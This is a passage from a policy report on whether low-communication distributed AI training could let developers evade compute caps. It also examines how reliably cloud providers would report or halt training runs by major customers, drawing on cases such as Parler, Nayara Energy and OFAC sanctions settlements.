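*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) explains that one exchange involves as much data as in ordinary training. But exchanges happen only once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. Prime Intellect set H to 100 for INTELLECT-1 and cut traffic by another factor of four by rounding each number from four bytes to one. The table shows the effect for the model's 10 billion weights.

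| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 GB | 23 seconds | 14 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, 100 steps | 40 GB | 38 minutes | 140 megabits per second |
| DiLoCo, 100 steps, one byte per number | 10 GB | 38 minutes | 35 megabits per second |

These figures count each set of differences once. In practice machines pass the data around a ring and send nearly twice as much, but the ratio between the methods stays the same. The last row is 400 times lower than the first, and a good home internet connection could carry it.

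### What INTELLECT-1 achieved

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines lent by 30 contributors, in up to eight data centers in five countries. Training began on four machines with eight H100 chips each and expanded to 14 machines, or 112 chips. It took 42 days in October and November 2024 and used 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Distance made the exchanges slower, but the long gaps between them kept the cost down:

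| Location of the machines | Typical time per exchange | Share of time spent computing | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges, for comparison | None | 100% | 43% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 96% | 41% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% | 37% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83% | 36% |

The run continued as machines joined and left, but when four of 12 dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

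INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 37.5%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, an older and smaller model trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Nobody trained the same model in a single data center for comparison, so these scores can't show how much training across distant data centers reduced its quality.

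A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For INTELLECT-1, that gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run of this size, which is about a seventeenth of the agreement's cap.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes Prime Intellect's next model, which used scattered machines for reinforcement learning. Contributors' machines produced the attempts at each task, and trusted central machines updated the weights. This arrangement needs less communication because the contributors don't have to average anything. But in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether the decentralised method caused this.

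### Larger runs, and how far they are from the frontier

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest published run of this kind, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part without approval. A program called a validator scored the contributions and chose which to include in each round, and a blockchain recorded and rewarded them.

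The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest changes. Out of every 4,096 numbers, each participant sent 64, using 14 bits for each number and its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. Each participant added most of the unsent remainder to the next round. Compressing the updates and exchanging them only every 30 steps cut traffic to less than a four-thousandth of what ordinary training would need.

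Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two other models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centers. The compute figures below were calculated by applying the formula above to their numbers. The MMLU scores are from a version of the test without worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's score is lower than the one given earlier.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
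|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

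Covenant-72B roughly matched the two conventional models, though it did somewhat worse than both on four of the seven tests. The developers trained their models on different data, so the comparison isn't controlled. Consilience, which used a different low-communication method, scored no better than guessing on an exam with four choices per question. A large training run over the internet can therefore work, but it can also waste a lot of compute.

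Covenant-72B took about half the compute at which the draft agreement would ban a run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more than GPT-5, although their developers rarely publish the figures.

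Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that the compute used in such runs grows about 20-fold a year. Growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B was slower, at eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. At Epoch's rate, a run over the internet would reach GPT-5's compute in a little over a year and a half, and at the slower rate in about three years. By then, frontier runs would use more compute than GPT-5 did. Epoch considers such training technically feasible at frontier scale but thinks its developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the main startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025. That would barely cover the cost of renting compute for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

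### How the method behaves as models and sites multiply

The original DiLoCo experiments used models of 60 to 400 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. With eight sites, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). An ordinary run with the same compute and duration reached 15.30 while exchanging updates 500 times as often. A third run spread the same compute over eight times as many sequential steps and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saves time when connections are slow, but it uses compute less efficiently than the longer run.

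Adding sites soon brought little benefit. Training with 64 sites used eight times as much compute as training with eight, but perplexity fell only to 14.96. Waiting longer between exchanges mattered less. When Douillard and colleagues increased the interval from 50 steps to 1,000, perplexity rose by 2.9%.

The main study of larger models is *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Rahman relies on it for the finding that the losses from infrequent exchanges and from averaging many copies both shrink as models grow. Rahman estimates that a 250-billion-parameter model exchanging updates every 50 steps would lose about 9% of its compute to the long interval between exchanges. The experiments behind that estimate used models with at most 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, so the effect of training across thousands of sites is still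 a guess.

### Rahman's estimate of what a cap would miss

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, and tests whether low-communication training would undermine that draft. Rahman considers a well-funded developer that ignores the law and spreads its chips over many sites. Each site has no more computing speed than 16 H100s, so none would have to register on the basis of its speed. The sites have internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and the authorities are looking for them.

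Rahman's simulator converts the operations that the chips perform into the compute that a single data center would need for the same progress:

**single-site equivalent = operations performed × efficiency**

The efficiency factor combines the losses from infrequent exchanges, compressed updates and averaging many copies. In the largest scenarios, where groups of sites share one copy of the model, it also includes the loss from compressing the data those sites send one another. A further adjustment lowers the result when small sites limit the developer to a smaller model than its compute could support.

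| Single-site equivalent (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Sites | Cost of hardware | Efficiency | Quality matches a well-planned single-site run of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU notification threshold | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | Estimate for GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 42% | 1.9 × 10^25 |
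| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row is easy to believe, because Covenant-72B has already come within a factor of about two of it. The run in the last row is about 200 times larger than any published run, and it would be very inefficient. Its 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s and could need up to two years. A single data center could reach 10^26 FLOP with 29,000 H100s in 100 days. The scattered run would therefore take up to 19 times as many chip-days, and its model would only be about as good as one trained in a single data center with a fifth of the compute.

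The two-year limit comes from a model of when a long run stops being worthwhile. If chips, training methods and budgets improve quickly, a developer does better to start later with better equipment. The longest sensible run is:

**longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip performance per dollar + growth rate of training efficiency + growth rate of spending)**

At recent growth rates, the answer is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes the draft agreement would slow all three, which raises the answer to 740 days. That assumption favours the developer, but Rahman finds six-month operations could still exceed the thresholds by a wide margin.

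Rahman also assumes, in the developer's favour, that it has tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text for the largest runs, more than anyone has so far collected from the open web, and that every site finishes its work on time. However, Rahman usually assumes that the methods perform worse at large scale than published experiments suggest, and new methods may reduce the losses. The largest scenarios still extrapolate from those experiments to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

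Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware below every proposed registration threshold, and that technical countermeasures alone are not enough. The extra cost makes this unattractive today, but a developer blocked by regulation might pay it. The conclusion is convincing for a cap of 10^24 FLOP and plausible for 10^25. At 10^26 it depends on untested extrapolation and on a developer spending $3.8 billion without anyone reporting it. Rahman regards the people needed to buy, install and repair hardware for thousands of sites as one of the best sources of information about an illegal run.

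### A few large sites or many small ones

The developer Rahman describes buys its chips, so cloud providers never see it. Providers are in a much better position to enforce limits on a developer that rents a few large sites.

If four providers each rent the developer 7,250 H100s for 100 days, the chips could together perform 10^26 FLOP, but each provider would record only 2.5 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues proposed detecting runs that move from one provider to the next by watching how much computing speed the customer has on any given day. That wouldn't work here, because each provider supplies only a quarter of the total speed. If INTELLECT-1's results within the United States are a guide, exchanges between the data centers would take up only about 4% of the time. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make this kind of splitting much more feasible, though they don't know how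 likely developers are to try it.

However, each provider would still have a customer paying it $35 million to $52 million, probably after negotiating with its sales team. The provider would know the customer's name and, if it followed Egan and Heim's proposal, would have records of the customer's owners, but it would not know how much the customer was buying from all providers combined.

Large developers also have lawful reasons to split a run. Transformer explains that five gigawatts of electricity are hard to find in one place. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center, though the distances between them aren't public. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build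 multi-gigawatt data centers first. A rule that treated every multi-site run as suspicious would therefore flag ordinary training runs by the best-known companies.

When a training run is spread across many small rented sites, each provider sees much less of it. Sixteen H100s cost about $280,000 to $420,000 a year at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, an ordinary bill for a company or a university department. A provider could add up the usage of many such accounts if they had the same owner.

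Volunteer projects such as Covenant-72B are even harder to cover with a rule about customers, because each participant supplies its own chips and nobody rents the whole cluster. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised run might leave nobody able to switch it off, although no project had reached that point by mid-2025. Covenant-72B depended on its validator and on storage from the internet company Cloudflare, through which participants exchanged updates, so a government could have approached the people running either.

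### Pooling providers' records

The most direct way to handle the four-provider case is to add up the providers' records. Each provider would regularly report the customer's verified owners, number of chips and estimated FLOP to a central body. The body would see four reports for one customer and, after 50 days, a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It could then question the developer while there was still time to stop the run.

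This requires knowing who really owns each account, because two accounts listed under different owners would count as two customers. The total would also include inference and other work, so officials would need evidence that the sites were training one model. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data each site exchanges and with which addresses. A developer could try to conceal the connection, and Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would reveal it.

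Pooling information across providers reduces developers' privacy. Avellar and Grunewald, who want providers to share information in this way, rate their compute audits as "relatively invasive". A sudden increase in a developer's monthly total may reveal that it has started a large run, months before it announces the run. A central database would hold this information about every large developer and would attract spies and thieves.

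Avellar and Grunewald don't discuss the effect on competition, which could be serious. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with some of their own customers. If they could read one another's records, they would learn which customers were moving to a rival and how much those customers were buying, and could use this to set prices or plan their own models. The records should therefore go to a government office or an independent body that sends providers only alerts or orders. This would reduce the risk to competition, but it would give the government a detailed picture of the whole industry.

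### Lower registration thresholds

Pooling works only if each part of a run is large enough to report. If a developer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly among four providers, each provider has to report customers at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the run to be caught. If the developer used 40 providers, the reporting threshold would have to be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer could reach that with about 725 H100s in 100 days, for $3.5 million to $5.2 million. Many more companies spend that much, and most do not intend to train a frontier model.

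For owned chips, the equivalent step is to register smaller clusters. Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed, because a site with more memory can hold a larger model, and recommends requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman's cost estimates assume a threshold based on speed alone, although the draft described earlier already includes memory. Adding the memory limit would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would make an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP cost about 50% more. This helps, but it doesn't prevent the run. Rahman would combine it with a chip registry that checks locations, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice.

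Rahman rates the burden on everyone else as low, since a standard server with eight H100s has only half that memory. The burden would grow if the treaty's technical body used its power to lower the threshold to eight H100-equivalents. Any organisation with two such servers, including hospitals and university laboratories, would then have to tell the authorities where the servers were and who owned them. A large cloud company can spread the cost of registration over thousands of customers, but a small neocloud might have to hire someone to do it. A low threshold could therefore push more business towards the largest providers, unless the government kept the forms short and paid for the checks itself.

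### Counting linked sites together

Regulators could also treat all the sites working on one model as a single cluster. The draft agreement already counts chips working on the same job together, wherever they are. Under that definition, INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s would have formed a cluster seven times the registration threshold, even though each machine had only eight chips. Developers couldn't then claim a run was legal because each part was small.

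An operator can apply such a rule only to its own buildings, because it doesn't know how a rival's are connected. The developer would therefore have to declare every site it used for a run, and the central body could compare the declaration with the providers' records. The declaration would reveal more than a compute total does, because it would show which suppliers the developer depended on and how it divided its work among them, but the providers don't need to see it.

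The rule could also discourage developers such as Anthropic from using several clouds. If linking two providers' sites meant more paperwork or slower approval, a developer would have a reason to keep everything with one provider. A provider might also refuse to host part of a run if it couldn't check the other sites. Regulators could limit this effect by applying the same duties to all runs of a given size, however many sites they used.

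In volunteer projects, the rule would make dozens of contributors jointly responsible for a training run that none of them controlled. Kryś and colleagues see benefits in such projects, including a counterweight to the largest companies and a way to train on private data without moving it. A high threshold for the combined cluster would exempt most of them. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a project twice the size of Covenant-72B would be close to the limit, and the authorities would have to decide which participants to hold responsible.

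## Whether cloud providers act against their own customers

Pooling records across providers works only if each provider reports honestly, and enforcing a training cap also requires providers to cut off customers. Amazon and Microsoft have both cut off customers, sometimes within days. But those customers were a tiny part of their business, while a training cap might require a provider to act against a developer that accounts for a large part of its future sales.

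### Three customers that lost service

| Customer and provider | Who wanted the cut-off | How fast the provider acted | What it could see | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler; Amazon (2021) | Amazon itself, after complaints about violent posts | Four to five days after the Capitol riot | The posts | Parler's fees; it also had to defend a lawsuit |
| Nayara Energy; Microsoft (2025) | Nobody is known to have ordered it, but the EU had just sanctioned Nayara | Four or ten days after the sanctions, depending on the account | Nayara's name on a sanctions list | Little, since it restored service within days; it also faced a lawsuit |
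| An Israeli intelligence unit; Microsoft (2025) | Journalists and some of Microsoft's own staff | 50 days after the first press report | Its own business records | Fees for some services; the defence ministry remained a customer |

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account because Parler couldn't control posts encouraging violence. Parler went offline the following night. It sued AWS, but admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

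The judge refused to make AWS restore Parler's service while the case continued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) explains that Parler pointed to a clause giving it 30 days to fix a breach, but the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, which it had whenever a customer broke its rules. A provider with a similar contract could stop a forbidden training run the same day. But the largest developers negotiate their own contracts and may have insisted on more protection.

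AWS said it had complained to Parler repeatedly in the weeks before the shutdown. Parler's chief executive said AWS had seemed keen to expand the relationship. If both are right, AWS knew about the breaches and kept selling to Parler until the riot made it an embarrassing customer. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that ten days after the shutdown, Parler had only a bare-bones website, which relied on a Russian-owned service. A developer that needed 29,000 connected H100s would find it even harder to replace its provider.

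On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's e-mail and other services. This happened on 22 July according to Reuters' *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (2025), or on 28 July according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The earlier date seems more likely, because Nayara was already in court by the 28th. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off, and that Microsoft was withholding data and software Nayara had paid for.

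Microsoft restored all of Nayara Energy's services on 30 July, shortly before a hearing in the Delhi High Court. It said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Microsoft didn't publicly explain the reversal, but an adverse ruling in a large market may have worried it more than the EU did. A provider enforcing an American training cap in a country without one could face the same choice between foreign regulators and local courts. It would have a better case if it stopped only the training run and left the customer's e-mail and files alone.

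The third case is the most relevant to monitoring. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinian civilians on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a review on 15 August and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company never looked at the customer's data. It relied on financial statements, internal documents and messages, which showed the amount of storage Israel's defense ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the reporters because their sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

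So a provider can find enough in its own records to act on an allegation, even when it can't read a customer's data. But Microsoft presumably had much of this information before the article appeared and didn't act on it. The unit also moved its data soon after the first story, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, so the cut-off came too late to deny it the files. A developer under investigation could copy its half-trained model in the same way.

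Microsoft ended a few services to Israel but continued to provide cybersecurity services. Two weeks later, Amnesty International and other groups published a letter asking it to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025). Ending only a few services had let Microsoft respond to criticism without losing the customer. A provider under pressure over a training run might similarly stop one job but leave the developer with enough chips to restart it elsewhere.

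In all three cases, somebody outside the provider drew attention to the customer. A training run produces no public posts, and few outsiders would know how much compute it had used, so a provider might never face the pressure that led Amazon and Microsoft to act.

### What the sanctions settlements found

Companies also have to refuse customers the US government has sanctioned. Amazon and Microsoft have both reached settlements with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, for failing to do so.

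| | Amazon, 2020 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the failures | November 2011 to October 2018 | July 2012 to April 2019 |
| Value of the sales | About $269,000 | About $12.1 million |
| Maximum penalty | $1.04 billion | $404.6 million |
| Payment to OFAC | $134,523 | $2.98 million |
| Payment as a share of the maximum | 0.01% | 0.7% |

Amazon's sanctions failures mostly involved cheap retail goods. Its software didn't flag orders addressed to "Yalta, Krimea", although Crimea was under sanctions, and in several hundred cases it missed the correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the sanctions list. OFAC (2020) also found that Amazon had reported 362 permitted transactions too late, which cancelled the permission. A training rule with a 15-day reporting deadline would depend on similar routine paperwork.

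Microsoft's failures are closer to the cloud business. It sold software through resellers that often didn't tell it who the final customer was. When it did know, its systems failed to combine names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases. They also missed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese, and companies that weren't on the sanctions list but were owned by sanctioned parties. Microsoft sometimes failed to recheck existing customers after the list changed.

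Some of Microsoft's employees in Russia seem to have evaded its checks on purpose. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned construction company in the oil and gas industry, the employees arranged orders under a pseudonym, according to OFAC (2023). In a related case, staff ordered licences for a Russian federal body on the Entity List in the names of unlisted parties, and others added licences for a warship builder to its affiliates' contracts. Microsoft paid about $3.33 million in total for the two cases, according to BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023).

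A provider's sales staff might help disguise a customer that rents 29,000 H100s. They would have far more reason to do so for a contract worth $140 million to $210 million than for software licences. This is a greater risk than the provider misspelling the customer's name, which is unlikely with a customer that large.

The penalties were low because both companies reported themselves and OFAC judged the violations "non-egregious". For such cases, OFAC's guidelines start from half the value of each transaction. Amazon paid that amount, and Microsoft paid about a quarter of the value of its sales. At the same rates, a provider that hosted a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would pay between $35 million and $105 million, and at the lower end it might still make a profit.

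Leniency gives companies a reason to report their own violations. Microsoft found its violations through a review it started itself, which eventually involved more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers, and OFAC might otherwise never have learned of them. But the review came years after many of the sales. A regulator enforcing a training cap could limit leniency to providers that report a run before it finishes.

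### Nvidia's limit on Chinese rentals

In 2026 Nvidia reportedly began refusing to sell chips to cloud companies that rented too much of their capacity to Chinese customers, although Congress had not passed the law that worried Nvidia. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, which summarises a Financial Times report, the company introduced the condition over the summer. Its sales staff told customers verbally, and the condition applied to new contracts worldwide. Existing rentals could continue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*.

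In November CNBC reported that Nvidia had also warned buyers about the Remote Access Security Act. Nvidia thought the bill could expose itself and its customers to legal action, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and Nvidia did not respond to its questions, according to UA.News' *Nvidia will not sell chips to clients renting out more than 50%*. Nvidia has not published the policy. It told the Financial Times that US policy encouraged every cloud to "win business everywhere they can", which fits poorly with the reported limit.

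The accounts differ on whether the limit applies to a provider's chips, services or revenue, which could change which providers meet it. If Chinese customers paid 40% more per chip than others, a provider that rented them 45% of its chips would get about 53% of its revenue from them. That provider would meet the limit if it applied to chips but not if it applied to revenue.

A percentage limit also favours large providers. A company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to a Chinese developer, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, while a company with 1,000 could rent out only 490. Nvidia probably cared more about showing that its buyers weren't fronts for Chinese customers than about limiting how much anyone could train. BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence above the same threshold, half.

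A Singaporean cloud company said strict enforcement of the limit would "definitely hurt business" because it was hard to find enough customers outside China and the United States. Nvidia also cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half. It required Southeast Asian companies seeking to become its official cloud partners to use its tracking software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

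Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that after BIS issued its remote access rule in November, companies selling Nvidia's chips told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers entirely. This went further than the rule, which still allows small rentals without a licence. Faisal (2026), summarising a report in The Information, writes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia now also requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips.

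Nvidia's strictness is only weak evidence of what a cloud company would do if it had built a data center for one developer. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, so it could sell a refused order to somebody else, and Singh reports that sellers were already looking for new buyers. The cloud company would lose much more than Nvidia by refusing service. Nvidia was also under heavy political pressure over chips that had reached China.

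### How much providers depend on OpenAI and Anthropic

A company's backlog is the value of the contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled. The latest widely reported figures for OpenAI's share of its main providers' backlogs date from late 2025.

| Provider | Total backlog | OpenAI's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | $625 billion | About $281 billion | 45% |
| Oracle, November 2025 | $523 billion | About $300 billion | 57% |
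| CoreWeave, September 2025 | $55.6 billion | Up to $22.4 billion | 40% |

Microsoft disclosed its percentage to investors. The other two are calculations from reported contract values and assume that each company's backlog included the whole contract. Oracle's $300 billion figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on a contract of about five years. All three shares may have changed during 2026, when CoreWeave and Microsoft also signed contracts with Anthropic.

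OpenAI's share of current revenue was lower, because much of the contracted capacity was still to be built. CoreWeave already depended on a single customer for most of its revenue, with Microsoft providing 62% in 2024. If CoreWeave had cut off a user of the chips that Microsoft rented, it would have been acting against a customer of its own largest customer.

Some providers also own part of the developers they host. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. New investment usually dilutes existing owners, so these stakes have probably changed. Microsoft also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon agreed the following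 February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer may lose both rent and share value if it stops the developer's training run. If halting a major model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft's stake would lose $13.5 billion at the October 2025 valuation, at least 64 times the rent on a run of 10^26 FLOP. Owning shares could also help enforcement, because an investor may know more about a developer's plans than an ordinary supplier does, but the investor has little reason to tell a regulator.

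### What halting a major customer would cost

Stopping a training run may cost a provider nothing, because the developer may keep paying for the chips and use them to answer users' questions instead. Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft large minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity, although it would probably dispute the bill if the providers had switched the chips off.

The provider loses money if the chips sit idle or the developer leaves. The estimates below spread OpenAI's contracts evenly over five years and don't account for what the provider could earn by renting the chips to someone else.

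| Event | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| A provider stops a run on day 50 and the customer keeps paying | None |
| A provider switches off 29,000 H100s for the last 50 days of a run | $70 million to $105 million |
| CoreWeave loses OpenAI | About $4.5 billion a year |
| SpaceX loses Anthropic, at the rent in their first agreements | About $15 billion a year |
| Microsoft loses OpenAI | About $56 billion a year |
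| Oracle loses OpenAI | About $60 billion a year |

Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI as a customer. Its total revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $282 billion, five times what OpenAI would pay it each year. Oracle's was about $57 billion, less than its OpenAI contract is worth per year. CoreWeave would lose about $1.1 billion a quarter, and it paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026. Losing OpenAI could therefore leave it unable to pay its lenders, unless it quickly found another customer.

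A cloud provider that stopped a single company for breaking the rules could fairly easily find another customer, since other developers would want the chips. Finding one would be much harder after a new worldwide cap, because every large developer would need fewer chips for training at the same time and rents would probably fall.

These figures also show how much bargaining power a developer would have. Even if OpenAI never made a threat, Oracle would have to consider that it might lose the next contract if it reported OpenAI. Oracle would have some power too, since OpenAI couldn't move several gigawatts of computing to another provider within a few months. But in a borderline case, a provider would still have a strong reason to give the customer the benefit of the doubt.

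### When the provider is also the developer

A regulator that asks Google to report on Google DeepMind is asking the company to act against itself. If it stopped a training run, Google would lose a model it needs to compete with OpenAI, rather than rental income from a customer. The managers who decided whether to stop the run would also be the ones who had approved it.

Separating duties within the company might help a little. After its sanctions failures, Microsoft gave its sales staff daily responsibility for compliance, had a second group, independent of sales, test their work every quarter, and had auditors who report to the board check both. A developer could put a similar group in charge of its compute records, with a duty to send them directly to the regulator. The board and chief executive could still overrule, replace or underfund that group, as TD Bank's executives underfunded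 theirs.

Google also hosts Anthropic, a competitor that it partly owns. Google might be lenient to protect its investment and its contract, or strict to delay a rival's model, so even an honest decision would look suspicious. Parler accused Amazon of cutting it off to help Twitter. The judge rejected this partly because Amazon didn't yet host Twitter's main service, so it had not treated two similar customers differently. Google would have no such defence if it stopped Anthropic's training run while its own laboratory continued one of the same size.

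The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator points out that the largest cloud providers are at once suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the companies they host. It reports that the US Federal Trade Commission found them favoring large companies they had invested in over smaller startups when allocating scarce chips. The Accelerator wants Congress to require separation between cloud computing and the providers' other businesses, equal treatment of customers, and customer checks across the industry.

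Separating Google's cloud business from Google DeepMind would help enforce a training cap by making DeepMind an ordinary customer with a contract and bills. But the new cloud company might depend on DeepMind as heavily as Oracle depends on OpenAI. Congress would also have to make clear that equal treatment didn't prevent a provider from stopping a training run when the government ordered it to. A simpler measure is to have the regulator set a threshold, receive the records of every large run and order the halt itself, so that Google would have no discretion to use against a competitor. This wouldn't make Google's records of its own runs any more reliable.

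### Would providers obey?

People who trust providers to enforce a limit can point to how quickly companies react when the law is clear and the penalty serious. Nvidia, the chip sellers and ByteDance's lenders all pulled back within weeks of the November rule. Cloud companies with large government contracts, publicly traded shares and a constant need for new chips have a lot to lose from defying a direct order.

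Sceptics can reply that these companies acted against customers they could replace, at the request of the government of their biggest market. When renting to Chinese companies was lawful, providers did so eagerly. Oracle, for example, reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia. The industry has also tried to limit its duties, in its comments on the 2024 customer identification rule and its protests against the Diffusion Rule.

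Companies can also disclose less. According to a JPMorgan note reported by NDTV Profit, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after export controls began, and Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. A billing address doesn't show where a chip ends up, so the increase doesn't prove smuggling, but the figure was one of the few clues available to the public.

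No known case directly tests the sceptics' claim, because no cloud provider has had to cut off a customer on which its business depended. Oracle could be the first if its deal with Tencent is under way, because it would then need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the deal. Cutting off Tencent would still be an easier decision than acting against OpenAI, an American company and a much larger customer.

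The available evidence suggests that providers would usually obey an order to stop a particular run, because the order would be specific and hard to deny having received. They are much less likely to look for violations or to report an important customer on suspicion. In both the Israeli unit's case and its own sanctions failures, for example, Microsoft had relevant information long before anyone there used it. A cap should therefore depend as little as possible on a provider's suspicion. Providers could report the chips and hours of every customer above a fixed size, whether or not anything seemed wrong, and let officials decide which to investigate.

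### What would make providers more reliable

A provider that cares only about money will comply if:

**penalty × chance of being caught > profit from keeping the customer**

Suppose SpaceX made a 20% profit, or $3 billion a year, on its $15 billion-a-year contract with Anthropic, and believed it would lose the contract if it enforced a cap. If it had a 50% chance of being caught failing to enforce the cap, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion to outweigh one year's profit. If the chance were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $30 billion. The maximum penalties in the January 2024 proposal and SB 1047 were far smaller.

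Governments rarely impose fines of $30 billion, so it is more practical to audit providers frequently and raise their chance of being caught. The auditor should answer to the regulator, because an auditor chosen and paid by the provider would also have a financial reason not to report its own customer.

Other penalties may be more persuasive than fines. A regulator could deny a provider more chips, a threat made in the Diffusion Rule, or hold executives personally responsible for false reports. But the chip sellers' response to the November rule suggests that companies frightened by very harsh penalties refuse lawful customers as well. Under a training cap, those customers would probably be small or foreign developers whose business a provider could easily do without.

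Legal immunity would make it less risky for cloud providers to act against their customers. American law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious-activity reports they file, and forbids them to tell the customer about a report. Similar protection would let a cloud company report a developer or carry out a halt without fear of being sued for breach of contract. It should cover only honest reports and compliance with official orders, and the developer needs a quick way to appeal, since a mistaken halt could cost it tens of millions of dollars. Immunity under American law would not have helped Microsoft in Delhi, so a treaty would have to require other countries' courts to respect it too.

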